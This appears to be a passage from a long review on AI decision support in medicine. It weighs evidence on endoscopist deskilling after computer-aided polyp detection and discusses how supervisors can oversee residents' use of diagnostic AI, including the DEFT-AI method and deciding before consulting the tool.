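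If these patterns are common, late-career endoscopists make fewer errors caused by the tool mainly because they don't use it, so they also go without its correct alerts. Küper's experienced dermatologists similarly discounted advice in general. Non-use might also help explain why CADe often performs worse in routine practice than in trials, where endoscopists keep it switched on.

Barkun and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Thirteen endoscopists across three career stages are too few to establish a trend, and two of them did not fit the pattern. The endoscopists also described their own behavior in interviews, and nobody checked their accounts against video. In the Stanford survey, enthusiasm for AI did not differ significantly between endoscopists with high and low ADRs, though ADR measures skill rather than career stage.

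### Errors that the trials do not count

Researchers designed the CADe trials to measure average benefit and rarely counted the errors endoscopists made by following the tool. Of the five trials in trainees and less experienced endoscopists, only the one in Hong Kong reported how many patients had complications. Altal and colleagues call the safety of CADe in this group "essentially untested".

CADe probably had a drawback in the Hong Kong trial, where endoscopists removed tissue that was neither cancerous nor precancerous at a rate of 52.1% with it and 35.0% without it. Some of these removals were probably commission errors, in which a trainee trusted a box around something harmless. But trainees may also have found more harmless polyps by looking more carefully, and the overall rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

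Omission errors are even harder to find. When a second examination reveals a missed adenoma, the trainee may never have exposed it, may have overlooked it because the tool drew no box around it, or may have seen a box and dismissed it. Researchers could distinguish these cases by recording the video with the boxes and reviewing it afterwards. They could then report how many adenomas trainees and experts each overlooked when no box appeared, and how many harmless polyps each group removed after a box appeared.

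## Endoscopists' performance after the tool is removed

An endoscopist who uses CADe still needs to be able to spot adenomas unaided, because the tool leaves some unmarked and is not always available. If regular use of CADe weakens that ability, this is called deskilling, the loss of a skill through reliance on a tool.

Suppose an endoscopist notices 80% of the adenomas that appear on the screen, CADe marks 90% of them, and their misses are unrelated. She overlooks 20% of the adenomas with the tool off, but only 2% with it on, a fifth of the 10% that CADe leaves unmarked. If her unaided detection rate falls to 60%, those figures double to 40% and 4%. Her misses rise by 20 percentage points with the tool off and by only 2 with it on, so researchers have looked for deskilling in unaided colonoscopies.

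### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four centres in Poland. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years of experience on average. The centres introduced CADe in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial, after which it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

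The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before CADe was introduced with those done on tool-free days in the three months after. The endoscopists' ADR fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

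The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the change was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the fall in ADR, since both measures dropped by about a fifth. The number of adenomas varies more between patients, so the same proportional change is harder to distinguish from chance. Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed at about 0.06, so any decline in detection may have mainly affected smaller growths.

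A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of CADe from other changes at the same time, and the patients differed between the two periods. More of the later patients were men, which should have raised the ADR, but they were also slightly younger. The adjustment used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over. It also grouped everyone without alarm symptoms together, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 35% of patients before CADe and 40% after.

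These details matter because the reason for a colonoscopy strongly predicts what the endoscopist will find. In the Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues, endoscopists working without CADe found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 55% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but only 28% of those with symptoms.

The number of diagnostic colonoscopies at the Polish centres, with and without CADe combined, also rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from waiting lists. The endoscopists' total workload may have risen less than these figures suggest, since they were no longer doing screening colonoscopies. But the waiting-list patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers had no data on withdrawal times, so they could not check whether endoscopists had started to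 hurry. Sánchez suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

In the later period, the endoscopists' ADR was 25.3% even with CADe, below the 28.4% they had achieved without it in the earlier period. A loss of unaided skill could explain this only if the tool failed to make up for the loss. A shift towards patients with fewer adenomas would be a simpler explanation, because it would lower detection with and without the tool.

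Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently, suggesting that CADe may look useful in randomised trials partly because using it has made endoscopists perform worse in the comparison group. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial's comparison group had used CADe before.

Zhou also points out that the overall unaided ADR was only 25.7%, well below the American target of 35%, so the result may not apply to endoscopists with higher rates. Part of that gap is probably due to the patients, since endoscopists usually find more adenomas in screening than in diagnostic colonoscopies. The ADR fell most at the two centres with the highest starting rates, from 39.7% to 27.6% and from 29.4% to 21.0%. Regression to the mean could explain why those two fell most, but it does not explain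 well why the rate fell at all four centres, since nobody had selected them for high rates.

Five of the 19 endoscopists account for roughly two thirds of the overall fall in adenoma detection rate (ADR). These five, the only women in the study, performed about a quarter of the colonoscopies, and their ADR dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The ADR of the 14 men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Five people are too few to show much about women endoscopists in general, but because the result depends so heavily on them, it is more fragile than one would expect from 1,443 colonoscopies.

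Even if CADe caused the fall, the endoscopists may have concentrated less on tool-free days rather than lost a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that over-reliance could leave clinicians less motivated and less focused. The analysis includes 734 colonoscopies with CADe, fewer than 40 per endoscopist. The endoscopists had also used the tool in other procedures, but a few months is a short time to lose an ability built up over decades. They could recover from a lapse in attention much faster than from a loss of skill.

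In a 2025 letter with the same title as the Polish paper, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues propose "skill reallocation" instead. They suggest that endoscopists who can rely on CADe to spot polyps may put more effort into exposing the bowel lining and deciding what to do about each growth. This shift could benefit patients while the tool is on but harm them when it is off. Budzyń and colleagues, in their reply to this and other letters, describe their work as hypothesis-generating.

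### Do endoscopists search less?

Both the Polish and the Norwegian researchers point to reduced visual search as a possible mechanism, citing a 2022 eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues. Twenty-one participants with varying experience of colonoscopy watched 29 video clips with and without CADe. The software detected polyps in a median of 1.16 seconds. The participants took almost as long with it (2.90 seconds) as without it (2.97 seconds). With CADe, their eyes travelled a shorter distance, and they mistook normal lining for a polyp more often.

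This change would cause deskilling only if it became a habit. An endoscopist would first let the boxes direct her eyes, then keep the same narrow search pattern when the tool was off. Troya's experiment supports only the first step, because it measured eye movements with the tool on and did not test anyone's later unaided work.

There is good evidence that where endoscopists look affects what they find. *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, a news report from the American Gastroenterological Association, describes a randomised trial with 400 patients. Endoscopists whose withdrawal was guided by eye-tracking feedback had an adenoma detection rate of 53.3%, compared with 39.2% for usual colonoscopy.

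However, less eye movement does not always mean a worse search. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*, an analysis of randomised trial data, links slow eye movements to finding adenomas. Endoscopists may need to rest their eyes on a growth for at least a tenth of a second to recognise it. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy*, a review, links higher detection to looking more at the edges of the screen and the bowel. Troya's participants may therefore have neglected the edges or looked more slowly at what was in front of them, and total eye travel does not show which.

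Watching a video is also easier than watching a screen while steering a camera. A Radboud University Medical Center registry entry, *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Polyp Detection (Discovery System)*, describes a completed eye-tracking study of 52 patients that could show whether CADe changes eye movements in live procedures.

### After a full phase with CADe

If the Polish endoscopists had lost a skill, the loss should have continued after they stopped using the tool. The Polish study could not test this because the endoscopists were still using the tool on other days. Pedersen and colleagues were able to test it because their trial included a final phase without CADe.

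The six experienced endoscopists found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before CADe and 27.2% after its removal (odds ratio 0.93, 0.76 to 1.12). From a starting rate of 28.3%, that interval corresponds to a final rate between about 23% and 31%. The endoscopists had performed an average of about 180 colonoscopies with the tool, far more than the average in the Polish analysis.

The trial therefore provides evidence against a lasting fall of six points, but not against one of four or five. It also could not detect a loss confined to polyps under 5 mm, where the Polish loss may have been concentrated. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the current studies of deskilling inconsistent, but chance could explain the difference between the Polish and Norwegian odds ratios, 0.69 and 0.93. If the true effects were the same, a gap at least this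 large would occur about 7% of the time.

The detection rate of the seven inexperienced endoscopists rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with CADe, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. More than half of the gain seemed to remain, almost entirely because of who performed the final colonoscopies. The three endoscopists who had found the fewest polyps from the start did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. If every endoscopist had returned to their original rate, the group's final rate would still have been 35.8%.

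After adjusting for differences between endoscopists, Pedersen and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) for the last phase compared with the first. For a group that starts at 31.9%, that interval corresponds to a final rate between about 27% and 39%. The inexperienced endoscopists may therefore have kept a useful gain, lost some ability or not changed.

Other changes could have hidden a loss in this group. By the last phase, the inexperienced endoscopists had about 17 more months of practice. Their patients were older (median age 61 instead of 56), and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease (15% instead of 26%). Endoscopists found fewer polyps in patients with that disease. These changes should all have raised detection, and the odds ratio of 1.03 does not adjust for the differences in patients. A comparison group of similar endoscopists who never used CADe would have shown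 how much improvement to expect without it.

Individual endoscopists also differed in ways the averages don't show. Three of the experienced endoscopists found polyps less often after CADe than before it, and three found them more often. One endoscopist's detection rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, though the latter performed only 47 colonoscopies in the final phase.

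Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may occur while endoscopists alternate between working with and without CADe, then fade after the tool is removed. The experienced group's colonoscopies in the last phase took place an average of four months after those with the tool, which might have been long enough for these endoscopists to recover. Separate results for the first weeks after removal would help test this.

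### Three years of working with and without CADe

If alternating use is the cause, endoscopists who alternate for years should also get worse. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied endoscopists at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. Half the endoscopy rooms had CADe, so the same endoscopists worked both with and without it. The study compared 2,356 patients examined with CADe to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

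The researchers split the endoscopists into high and low detectors at an ADR of 25%, measured before CADe was introduced, and excluded colonoscopies by novices. They then tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total of how far results are above or below a target. In unaided colonoscopies, the high detectors' curves rose faster, while the low detectors' curves showed no significant change. The researchers concluded that unaided detection had not declined.

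Regression to the mean cannot explain the high detectors' result, because it would have pulled their rates down. But their total could rise without any improvement, because someone whose ADR stays at 35% keeps adding to a total measured against a target of 25%. Three years of practice could also have offset some harm from the tool, and a long-term trend could miss a dip in the first few months like the one in Poland. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, calls the study reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the CADe system.

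Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, drew a more worrying conclusion from the same data. They noted that the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high in the group without CADe, which also had more large adenomas and more adenomas with high-grade dysplasia (severely abnormal cells). They suggested that the tool distracts endoscopists from serious growths by drawing attention to trivial ones. Unlike deskilling, this harm would occur while the tool is on.

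In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team reported invasive cancer rates of 1.8% without CADe (31 cancers) and 0.7% with it (16 cancers). The rates for high-grade adenomas were 4.6% without CADe (79 adenomas) and 3.0% with it (72 adenomas).

These percentages do not match the number of patients. Thirty-one cancers among 2,356 patients would be 1.3%, and 79 high-grade adenomas would be 3.4%. The percentages would fit if they were shares of all the growths found, which would have to be about 1,700 without CADe and 2,400 with it. CADe would then lower the percentage of serious growths just by adding small ones to the total. The two groups had almost the same number of high-grade adenomas per patient. But a difference in cancers at least as large as the one found would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

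The reply argues that unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely cause. This is plausible, because matching can balance only the characteristics that researchers have recorded. The cancers averaged 20.6 mm in diameter, and CADe mainly helps with smaller, subtler growths. The team also acknowledges that endoscopists worked both with and without CADe throughout, so its direct effects are hard to separate from any skill they gained by using it.

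### Endoscopists who trained with CADe

In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six new endoscopists at one centre in Poland. Three had trained with CADe and three without it, and each had to complete at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers reviewed the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each endoscopist performed without the tool after training.

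The endoscopists who had trained with CADe had an unaided ADR of 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found sessile lesions, which are flatter and harder to see, in 12.5% of patients versus 7.1%. Their median withdrawal time was nine minutes versus eight, though withdrawal time was missing for 38% of the colonoscopies. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the trainees learned to inspect the lining more thoroughly because of frequent alerts, including false alarms.

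The confidence interval for the difference in ADR, 2.9 to 7.6 points, makes this result look more certain than it is because it treats the 6,000 patients as independent. The comparison is between three endoscopists who trained with CADe and three who did not. Even if everyone in the first group had outperformed everyone in the second, a random split of the six would produce that result one time in 20. The trainees were also not randomly assigned, their mentors varied, and the researchers had no record of their ADRs during training.

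The study also cannot show deskilling in the strict sense, because the trainees had no established skill to lose. Its results suggest that training with CADe does not inevitably leave endoscopists dependent on it, but they are weak evidence that such training is better.

### Novices and experts

The table compares the four clinical studies. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals for the odds ratio.

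| Study and endoscopists | Use of CADe | Unaided detection | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń: 19 experts (over 2,000 colonoscopies each) | On some days for about three months | ADR fell from 28.4% to 22.4%; 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Patients and number of procedures changed; no withdrawal times |
| Pedersen: 6 experienced (over 1,000) | A full phase, about 180 colonoscopies each | Polyps of at least 5 mm: 28.3%, then 27.2%; 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) | No group that never used CADe; small polyps not counted |
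| Pedersen: 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | A full phase, about 93 colonoscopies each | Polyps of at least 5 mm: 31.9%, then 36.3%; 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) | Extra practice could hide a loss; three did few final colonoscopies |
| Okumura: high and low detectors, no novices | In half the rooms for three years | No decline in ADR | One centre; three years of practice could offset a loss |
| Orzeszko: 6 newly trained | Three used it throughout training | ADR of 35.5% after training with CADe, 30.3% without | Only six endoscopists, not randomly assigned |

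Experts seem unlikely to suffer a large, lasting loss of skill after a few months of CADe. The experienced endoscopists in Pedersen's study performed about as well after using the tool as before, and those in Okumura's study did not decline over three years. A smaller loss, or a temporary one while the tool is still in use, remains possible. Only the Polish study found a decline, and its design leaves several other explanations open.

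Novices have shown no sign of losing skill so far, but the evidence on them is thinner. Pedersen's inexperienced group was still learning, so a loss would have been visible only if it outweighed the benefit of practice. Orzeszko's comparison is based on six people.

The studies do not show whether novices or experts are more vulnerable. Only Pedersen and colleagues followed both groups in the same setting, and their odds ratios of 1.03 and 0.93 are too close and too uncertain to show a difference. The editorial on Okumura's study says that the fall in performance in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but the Polish study included only experienced ones.

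None of the four studies measured how often endoscopists using CADe found the adenomas it missed. Unaided detection is only an indirect measure of this ability, because endoscopists may search differently when they expect CADe to mark lesions with boxes.

The endoscopists in these studies also had more unaided practice than many future users will. Those in Poland and Japan regularly worked without CADe, and the Norwegians used it for only one phase. Endoscopists at hospitals that leave the tool on for every colonoscopy could see a larger drop in their unaided performance over several years. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately, which these hospitals could do only by sometimes switching the tool off.

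## Supervising residents who use decision tools

Residents who use decision software from the start of their training may never develop the unaided skill their supervisors built before the software arrived. The supervisor may not notice, because a resident's correct answer may have come from the tool. The supervisor is also a poor safeguard against the tool's mistakes if both doctors see its suggestion before making up their minds.

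### One wrong suggestion and two doctors

Suppose a tool gives the wrong diagnosis for 100 chest X-rays. The rates here are illustrative. Without the tool, the resident would get 20 wrong and the consultant 10. If they read the X-rays separately and their errors are unrelated, they are both wrong on only 2. At least one of them is right on the other 98, and any disagreement prompts a second look.

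Now suppose the resident sees the tool's suggestions and misdiagnoses 50 cases. The consultant sees the same suggestions, along with the resident's agreement, and accepts the wrong diagnosis in 40% of those cases, so 20 errors go uncorrected.

| Arrangement | Resident wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both read without the tool | 20 | 2 |
| Resident uses the tool, consultant reads alone first | 50 | 5 |
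| Both see the suggestion first | 50 | 20 |

In this example, most of the protection comes from the consultant's independence. The consultant catches 45 of the resident's 50 errors when reading the X-rays alone first, and 30 when seeing the tool's suggestion first. Real figures for the first two rows would be higher, because some X-rays mislead everyone. The example also leaves out the X-rays on which the tool is right and prevents errors.

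A consultant may also treat the resident's agreement with the tool as a second opinion. If the resident has copied the tool, there is only one opinion, and the consultant is double counting, much like the radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied.

There is some evidence that shared advice makes readers agree more. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested an AI tool with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who saw its results from the start agreed with one another slightly more (kappa 0.55) than those who made a decision before seeing them (0.49).

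### Losing a skill, never acquiring it and learning it wrongly

*Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, describes three ways relying on AI could damage a clinician's skills. Deskilling is the loss of existing skills, which researchers have looked for among endoscopists. Never-skilling is the failure to develop an essential skill. Mis-skilling is learning something wrong because the tool's errors or biases have reinforced it.

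In their teaching slides, *Foundations of AI in Clinical Education*, Chang and Day (2025) compare losing a skill and never acquiring it to the effects of satellite navigation on drivers, who may forget the surrounding roads or never learn them.

Supervisors need different evidence to recognise each problem. They can detect deskilling only if they know how well the resident used to perform without the tool. To detect never-skilling, they need results from residents at the same stage who trained without the tool, because there is no earlier skill level to compare against. A mis-skilled resident should repeat the tool's typical errors when working unaided. For example, if a tool often mistakes a skin fold for a collapsed lung, the resident would make the same mistake with the tool switched off.

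*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* treats harmful switches as evidence of mis-skilling. But one harmful switch shows only that the advice changed one decision. To show that the clinician learned something wrong, researchers would have to find the clinician making the same error later, without the advice. The paper also points out that mis-skilling could happen at any career stage, whenever a clinician accepts wrong output without checking it.

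### Do residents learn from the tool?

In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) studied eight radiology residents in Brescia, Italy, four in their first year and four in their third. The residents rated the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays, scoring each of six lung regions from 0 to 3. The AI was BS-Net, an image model that had scored X-rays more accurately than the average radiologist in earlier tests.

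The residents read 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with AI scores available on demand, and 50 with the scores always on screen. In the on-demand condition, they requested the scores in 70% of cases, but less often for the most severe cases. Their errors were significantly smaller in both AI conditions than without AI. Agreement among the residents rose from 0.665 without AI to 0.788 with AI on demand and 0.813 with AI always shown, where 1 is perfect agreement.

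Differences between the sets of X-rays probably don't explain the improvement. Five qualified radiologists had made slightly larger errors on the two sets the residents read with AI, so those sets were, if anything, harder.

Savardi and colleagues also report that residents resisted the AI's larger errors, meaning those beyond the limit five experts considered acceptable (2 points on the 18-point total). This is encouraging, but large errors are the easiest to notice.

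The study measured how well residents performed with AI but did not test them afterwards without it, so it cannot show whether their own skill changed. *Learning from the machine* did include a later test without the tool. Eight radiology residents read 150 chest X-rays unaided, and the researchers then split them into two groups of equal ability. One group read 200 more X-rays with CAD as a second reader, the other read the same 200 without it, and both finished with 150 unaided. According to the full title, AI assistance is "not an effective learning tool", but a study this small could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

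A larger study of beginners had a more positive result. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran two field experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital, in which 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In the first, novices who trained with AI help were later more accurate than those who trained without it, both when they had AI help and when they did not. In the second, AI help during diagnostic work improved later unaided performance.

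In the first experiment, novices who had AI during training shared more errors than novices who had it during the diagnostic work itself. A resident and a consultant who learned from the same tool might therefore make some of the same mistakes even when it is switched off. In the second experiment, there were fewer shared errors in the unaided phase, so this is only a possibility.

He and colleagues suggest that a tool's effect on learning depends largely on what it shows and when. In the earlier research they review, people who received complete answers from AI tended to do worse once it was removed, while those who received hints were less affected. Help that came before learners had tried to understand the problem also seemed to interfere with learning. A resident may therefore learn more from seeing a marked region on a scan after a first attempt than from being given a finished diagnosis.

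### DEFT-AI and a missed blood clot

Abdulnour and colleagues propose a structured conversation for when a resident has used AI on a case. They call it DEFT-AI, after an existing teaching method whose steps are diagnosis, evidence, feedback and teaching. The conversation ends with a recommendation about the resident's future use of AI.

In an invented case, a resident sees a 46-year-old woman with an undiagnosed blood clot in her lung. She has sudden breathlessness, pain on breathing in and a mild fever. She had a knee operation two weeks ago, and an X-ray shows a faint patch at the base of one lung. The resident consults a language model, which suggests pneumonia, and the resident proposes antibiotics.

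- **Diagnosis.** The supervisor asks the resident to summarise the case and list the possible diagnoses, then asks which tool the resident used, what the prompt was and whether the answer changed anything. It turns out that the resident had first suspected a clot but dropped the idea after reading the answer. The prompt had not mentioned the operation.
- **Evidence.** They go through the findings for and against each diagnosis. The fever and the patch fit both, but the sudden onset and recent surgery point to a clot. The supervisor asks how the resident checked the suggestion. The resident had only read the model's own explanation, which is not independent evidence.
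- **Feedback.** The resident reflects first, and says that the explanation had made pneumonia seem settled. The supervisor adds that the original suspicion was sound and that the prompt left out a crucial fact.
- **Teaching.** The supervisor explains how to estimate the risk of a clot and which scan can confirm it. They then repeat the prompt with the operation included and ask the model for evidence against pneumonia.
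- **AI recommendation.** The resident may keep using the model, but only after writing down a list of possible diagnoses. For patients with chest pain, the supervisor will also review the prompts for now.

The patient's scan should not be delayed until this conversation ends. The method also works only if the supervisor recognises that something is wrong. A supervisor who had read the model's answer first might also have accepted the diagnosis of pneumonia, and would then have found the resident's replies satisfactory at every step.

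According to *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, HealthManagement's summary of the article, the recommendation can also cover the style of use. "Centaur" users give the AI specific tasks and keep critical decisions for themselves. "Cyborg" users work with the AI throughout a task. Abdulnour and colleagues recommend the centaur style for risky or uncertain tasks and the cyborg style for well-defined, low-risk ones.

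Teachers have adopted DEFT-AI quickly. It appears in UCSF's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI*, a resource for medical teachers, and in Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, slides for hospital doctors who teach. Abdulnour and colleagues offer it as a proposal, and its popularity is not evidence that it works. A trial would need to show that residents supervised this way make fewer harmful switches without rejecting more good advice.

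### Deciding before seeing the advice

The Ochsner slides recommend "commit-then-consult", in which residents settle on an answer before opening the tool. Sánchez offers a similar framework, not a finding, in which well-calibrated reliance means forming hypotheses first and treating the tool's output as one piece of evidence.

Fogliato and colleagues directly tested the effect of when radiologists see the AI's results. The radiologists looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results with the image, and eight saw them after recording a provisional decision. The accuracy figures in the table cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree.

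| | AI shown at once | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Wanted a second opinion on a finding that they reported and the AI did not flag | 11% | 6% |
| Wanted a second opinion on a finding that both reported | 1% | 3% |
| Considered the AI useful | 36% of images | 17% of images |

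Radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's answer followed the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. They changed their decision in only about 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed. Deciding first therefore seems to protect people from wrong advice mainly by making them less likely to change their minds. They also became less likely to want a colleague's opinion when the AI disagreed. Accuracy across all findings was almost the same, at 91% for radiologists who saw the AI's answer at once and 90% for those who decided first.

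These differences are small and uncertain. The four-point advantage when the AI was wrong could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The participants were also qualified radiologists with a median of nine years of experience. Residents who are much less accurate than the tool might lose more by keeping their first answers.

Recording a resident's first decision shows the supervisor what the resident thought before seeing the tool's advice. It need not take longer, since the two groups in Fogliato's study spent similar time per image. To keep residents from sticking to their first answer too readily, a supervisor could ask them to reconsider every disagreement with the tool and write down why they kept or changed their answer.

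### Unaided cases and known errors

Regularly having residents work through cases without the tool lets a supervisor see what they can do alone. HealthManagement's summary says supervisors may ask residents to present cases without AI for this purpose. The Ochsner slides suggest replacing one written assignment per teaching block with an oral presentation given without notes or AI.

Such exercises can show that a resident's skill is weak, but it is less clear that they prevent the weakness. The training studies compared learning with and without AI, and did not test how many unaided cases a resident needs. Researchers also do not seem to have tested whether regular unaided practice makes residents better at rejecting wrong advice when they use the tool again.

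Supervisors can also teach with errors the tool is known to make. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on AI systems that write clinical notes, proposes an exercise in which students review an AI-written note after a simulated consultation and correct its mistakes. A chest X-ray version might mix missed tumours and false alarms with correct results, so that residents practise telling the tool's errors from its correct results.

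Teaching residents to spot a tool's errors is a plausible but unproven way to prevent harmful switches. Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model, so trainees clearly have something to learn. But wrong advice still misled the doctors in Qazi's first trial, who had taken a course on AI, and feedback did little to help participants in Choudhury's pilot reject errors. Lessons made up only of errors could also make residents distrust good advice, so any test of this teaching should include cases where the tool is right.

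### Confidence, overrides and hard cases

Asking residents how sure they are takes a few seconds, and they should answer before they see the advice, because it can change their confidence. If a resident is unsure, that is a reason to look at the case more closely, but confidence is a poor reason not to, because residents in Friedman's study were confident in about a quarter of their wrong lists of diagnoses. Over many cases, a supervisor could compare a resident's stated confidence with the results and show the resident where they tend to be too sure. There is no direct evidence that this feedback makes residents less likely to follow wrong advice.

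Supervisors naturally notice overrides, the cases in which a resident rejects the tool's suggestion. If they review only those, they will miss every case in which a resident abandoned a correct decision to follow the tool's wrong advice, because the resident's final decision agrees with the tool.

The invented resident who read 100 mammograms shows how much this matters. That resident finished with 15 wrong answers.

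| Cases the supervisor could review | Number of cases | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Resident overrode the tool | 12 | 6 |
| Resident switched to the tool's answer | 13 | 4 |
| Resident and tool agreed from the start | 75 | 5 |

A supervisor who reviewed the overrides and the switches would see a quarter of the cases and two thirds of the errors. The supervisor can identify the switches only if the resident recorded a first decision, because otherwise the 13 switches look the same as the other 75 agreements. In the remaining five errors, the resident and the tool made the same mistake from the start. To find those, the supervisor would have to reread a random sample of agreed cases without seeing either answer. The proportions would differ in practice, but harmful switches will always be among the agreements.

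Hard cases deserve closer supervision because wrong advice seemed to do more harm on them in the mammography and liver pathology studies. Fogliato's results are consistent with this. On findings that radiologists often disagree about, those who saw the AI's output immediately reported 73% of what it flagged, compared with 64% for those who first made their own decision. On other findings, the two groups differed very little. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing their results, so it needs confirmation.

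Residents may not know which cases are hard for the tool, so a department could list the types of case on which the tool has failed locally and require a consultant to read those cases without seeing its suggestion. This check does not depend on a resident feeling unsure, but no trial has yet shown how many errors it would prevent.

### Guidance from professional bodies

Residents already use these tools, whether or not they have been taught how. In the American Medical Association article *Resident physicians are using health AI tools. Now what?*, Garvey (2025) says the debate over whether they should is effectively over and that training programmes must now decide how to teach AI literacy. In a 2026 survey cited in the Ochsner slides, 88.7% of American medical students used ChatGPT, while 31.6% reported any formal teaching on AI.

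Some professional bodies have begun to offer advice. AAAAI's *Teaching Fellows About AI* (2026), a handout from the American allergy specialists' society, recommends that supervisors use DEFT-AI with doctors in specialist training and have them think aloud and explain how they verified the AI's answer. The handout also groups AI tools under the competencies set by the ACGME, which accredits American residency programmes, but the society devised this grouping itself and accreditation does not require it.

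An editorial from the World Federation for Ultrasound in Medicine and Biology calls for curricula that keep unaided scanning and interpretation and add AI literacy. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, endorses this advice but acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in their profession.

*Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop, short enough to fit into an existing timetable. Internal medicine residents put clinical questions to language models, compare the answers and practise checking them more carefully when the risk to the patient is higher. This may raise awareness, but the results of Qazi's much longer course are a reason not to rely on the workshop for safety.

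Specialists' support for protective measures also goes beyond the evidence. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists in 10 countries, found broad support for steps to prevent deskilling. The survey asked for respondents' opinions but did not test their skills, and most of them worked where AI was still rare.

### The case for letting juniors use the tool

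All these measures take time. The simplest alternative is to keep the tool away from juniors, but without it the hypothetical resident would have got five more of the 100 mammograms wrong, and there may be no consultant nearby to catch such mistakes.

Several studies suggest that juniors gain more than seniors from good tools. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a scoping review, cites a study in which trainees reached the right diagnosis on 55% of brain scans with AI and 30% without it, while specialists did not benefit. In *Radiomics-Based AI Model to Assist Clinicians in Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis*, trainees and non-radiologists with AI performed about as well as specialists and radiologists without it. As in the pooled reviews, juniors may gain more partly because they have more room to improve, but their patients still benefit from the extra correct diagnoses.

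AI may also make up for scarce teaching. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes a randomised study of 12 residents learning to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who trained with CAD scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught face to face by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. The groups were tiny, but residents who would otherwise study alone might learn much less if a supervisor banned the tool.

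Juniors can get worse advice than experienced colleagues from the same software. AuntMinnie reports a study in which 12 readers used a language model to help diagnose 40 brain scans. Less experienced readers gained more from its help, but the model was more accurate when experienced readers described the scan to it. A supervisor who checks what a resident typed, as DEFT-AI recommends, may therefore improve both the advice and the resident's response to it.

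Consultants need help too. In an interview with the medical broadcaster ReachMD, Abdulnour recalls an intensive-care patient whose illness baffled leading specialists until an AI tool found a relevant case report. She left intensive care a few days after her treatment changed. One success does not show how often such searches mislead doctors, but it is a reason not to treat AI as an aid that doctors should outgrow.

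Senior radiologists also need checks, as Dratsch's mammography experiment showed. In Fogliato's study, the more experienced radiologists asked for second opinions less often, so a department that waits for consultants to seek help may miss some of their errors. It could have a colleague reread a sample of their cases without the tool. The resident could do this for some cases, reading alone while the consultant uses the tool, which would also give the resident unaided practice.
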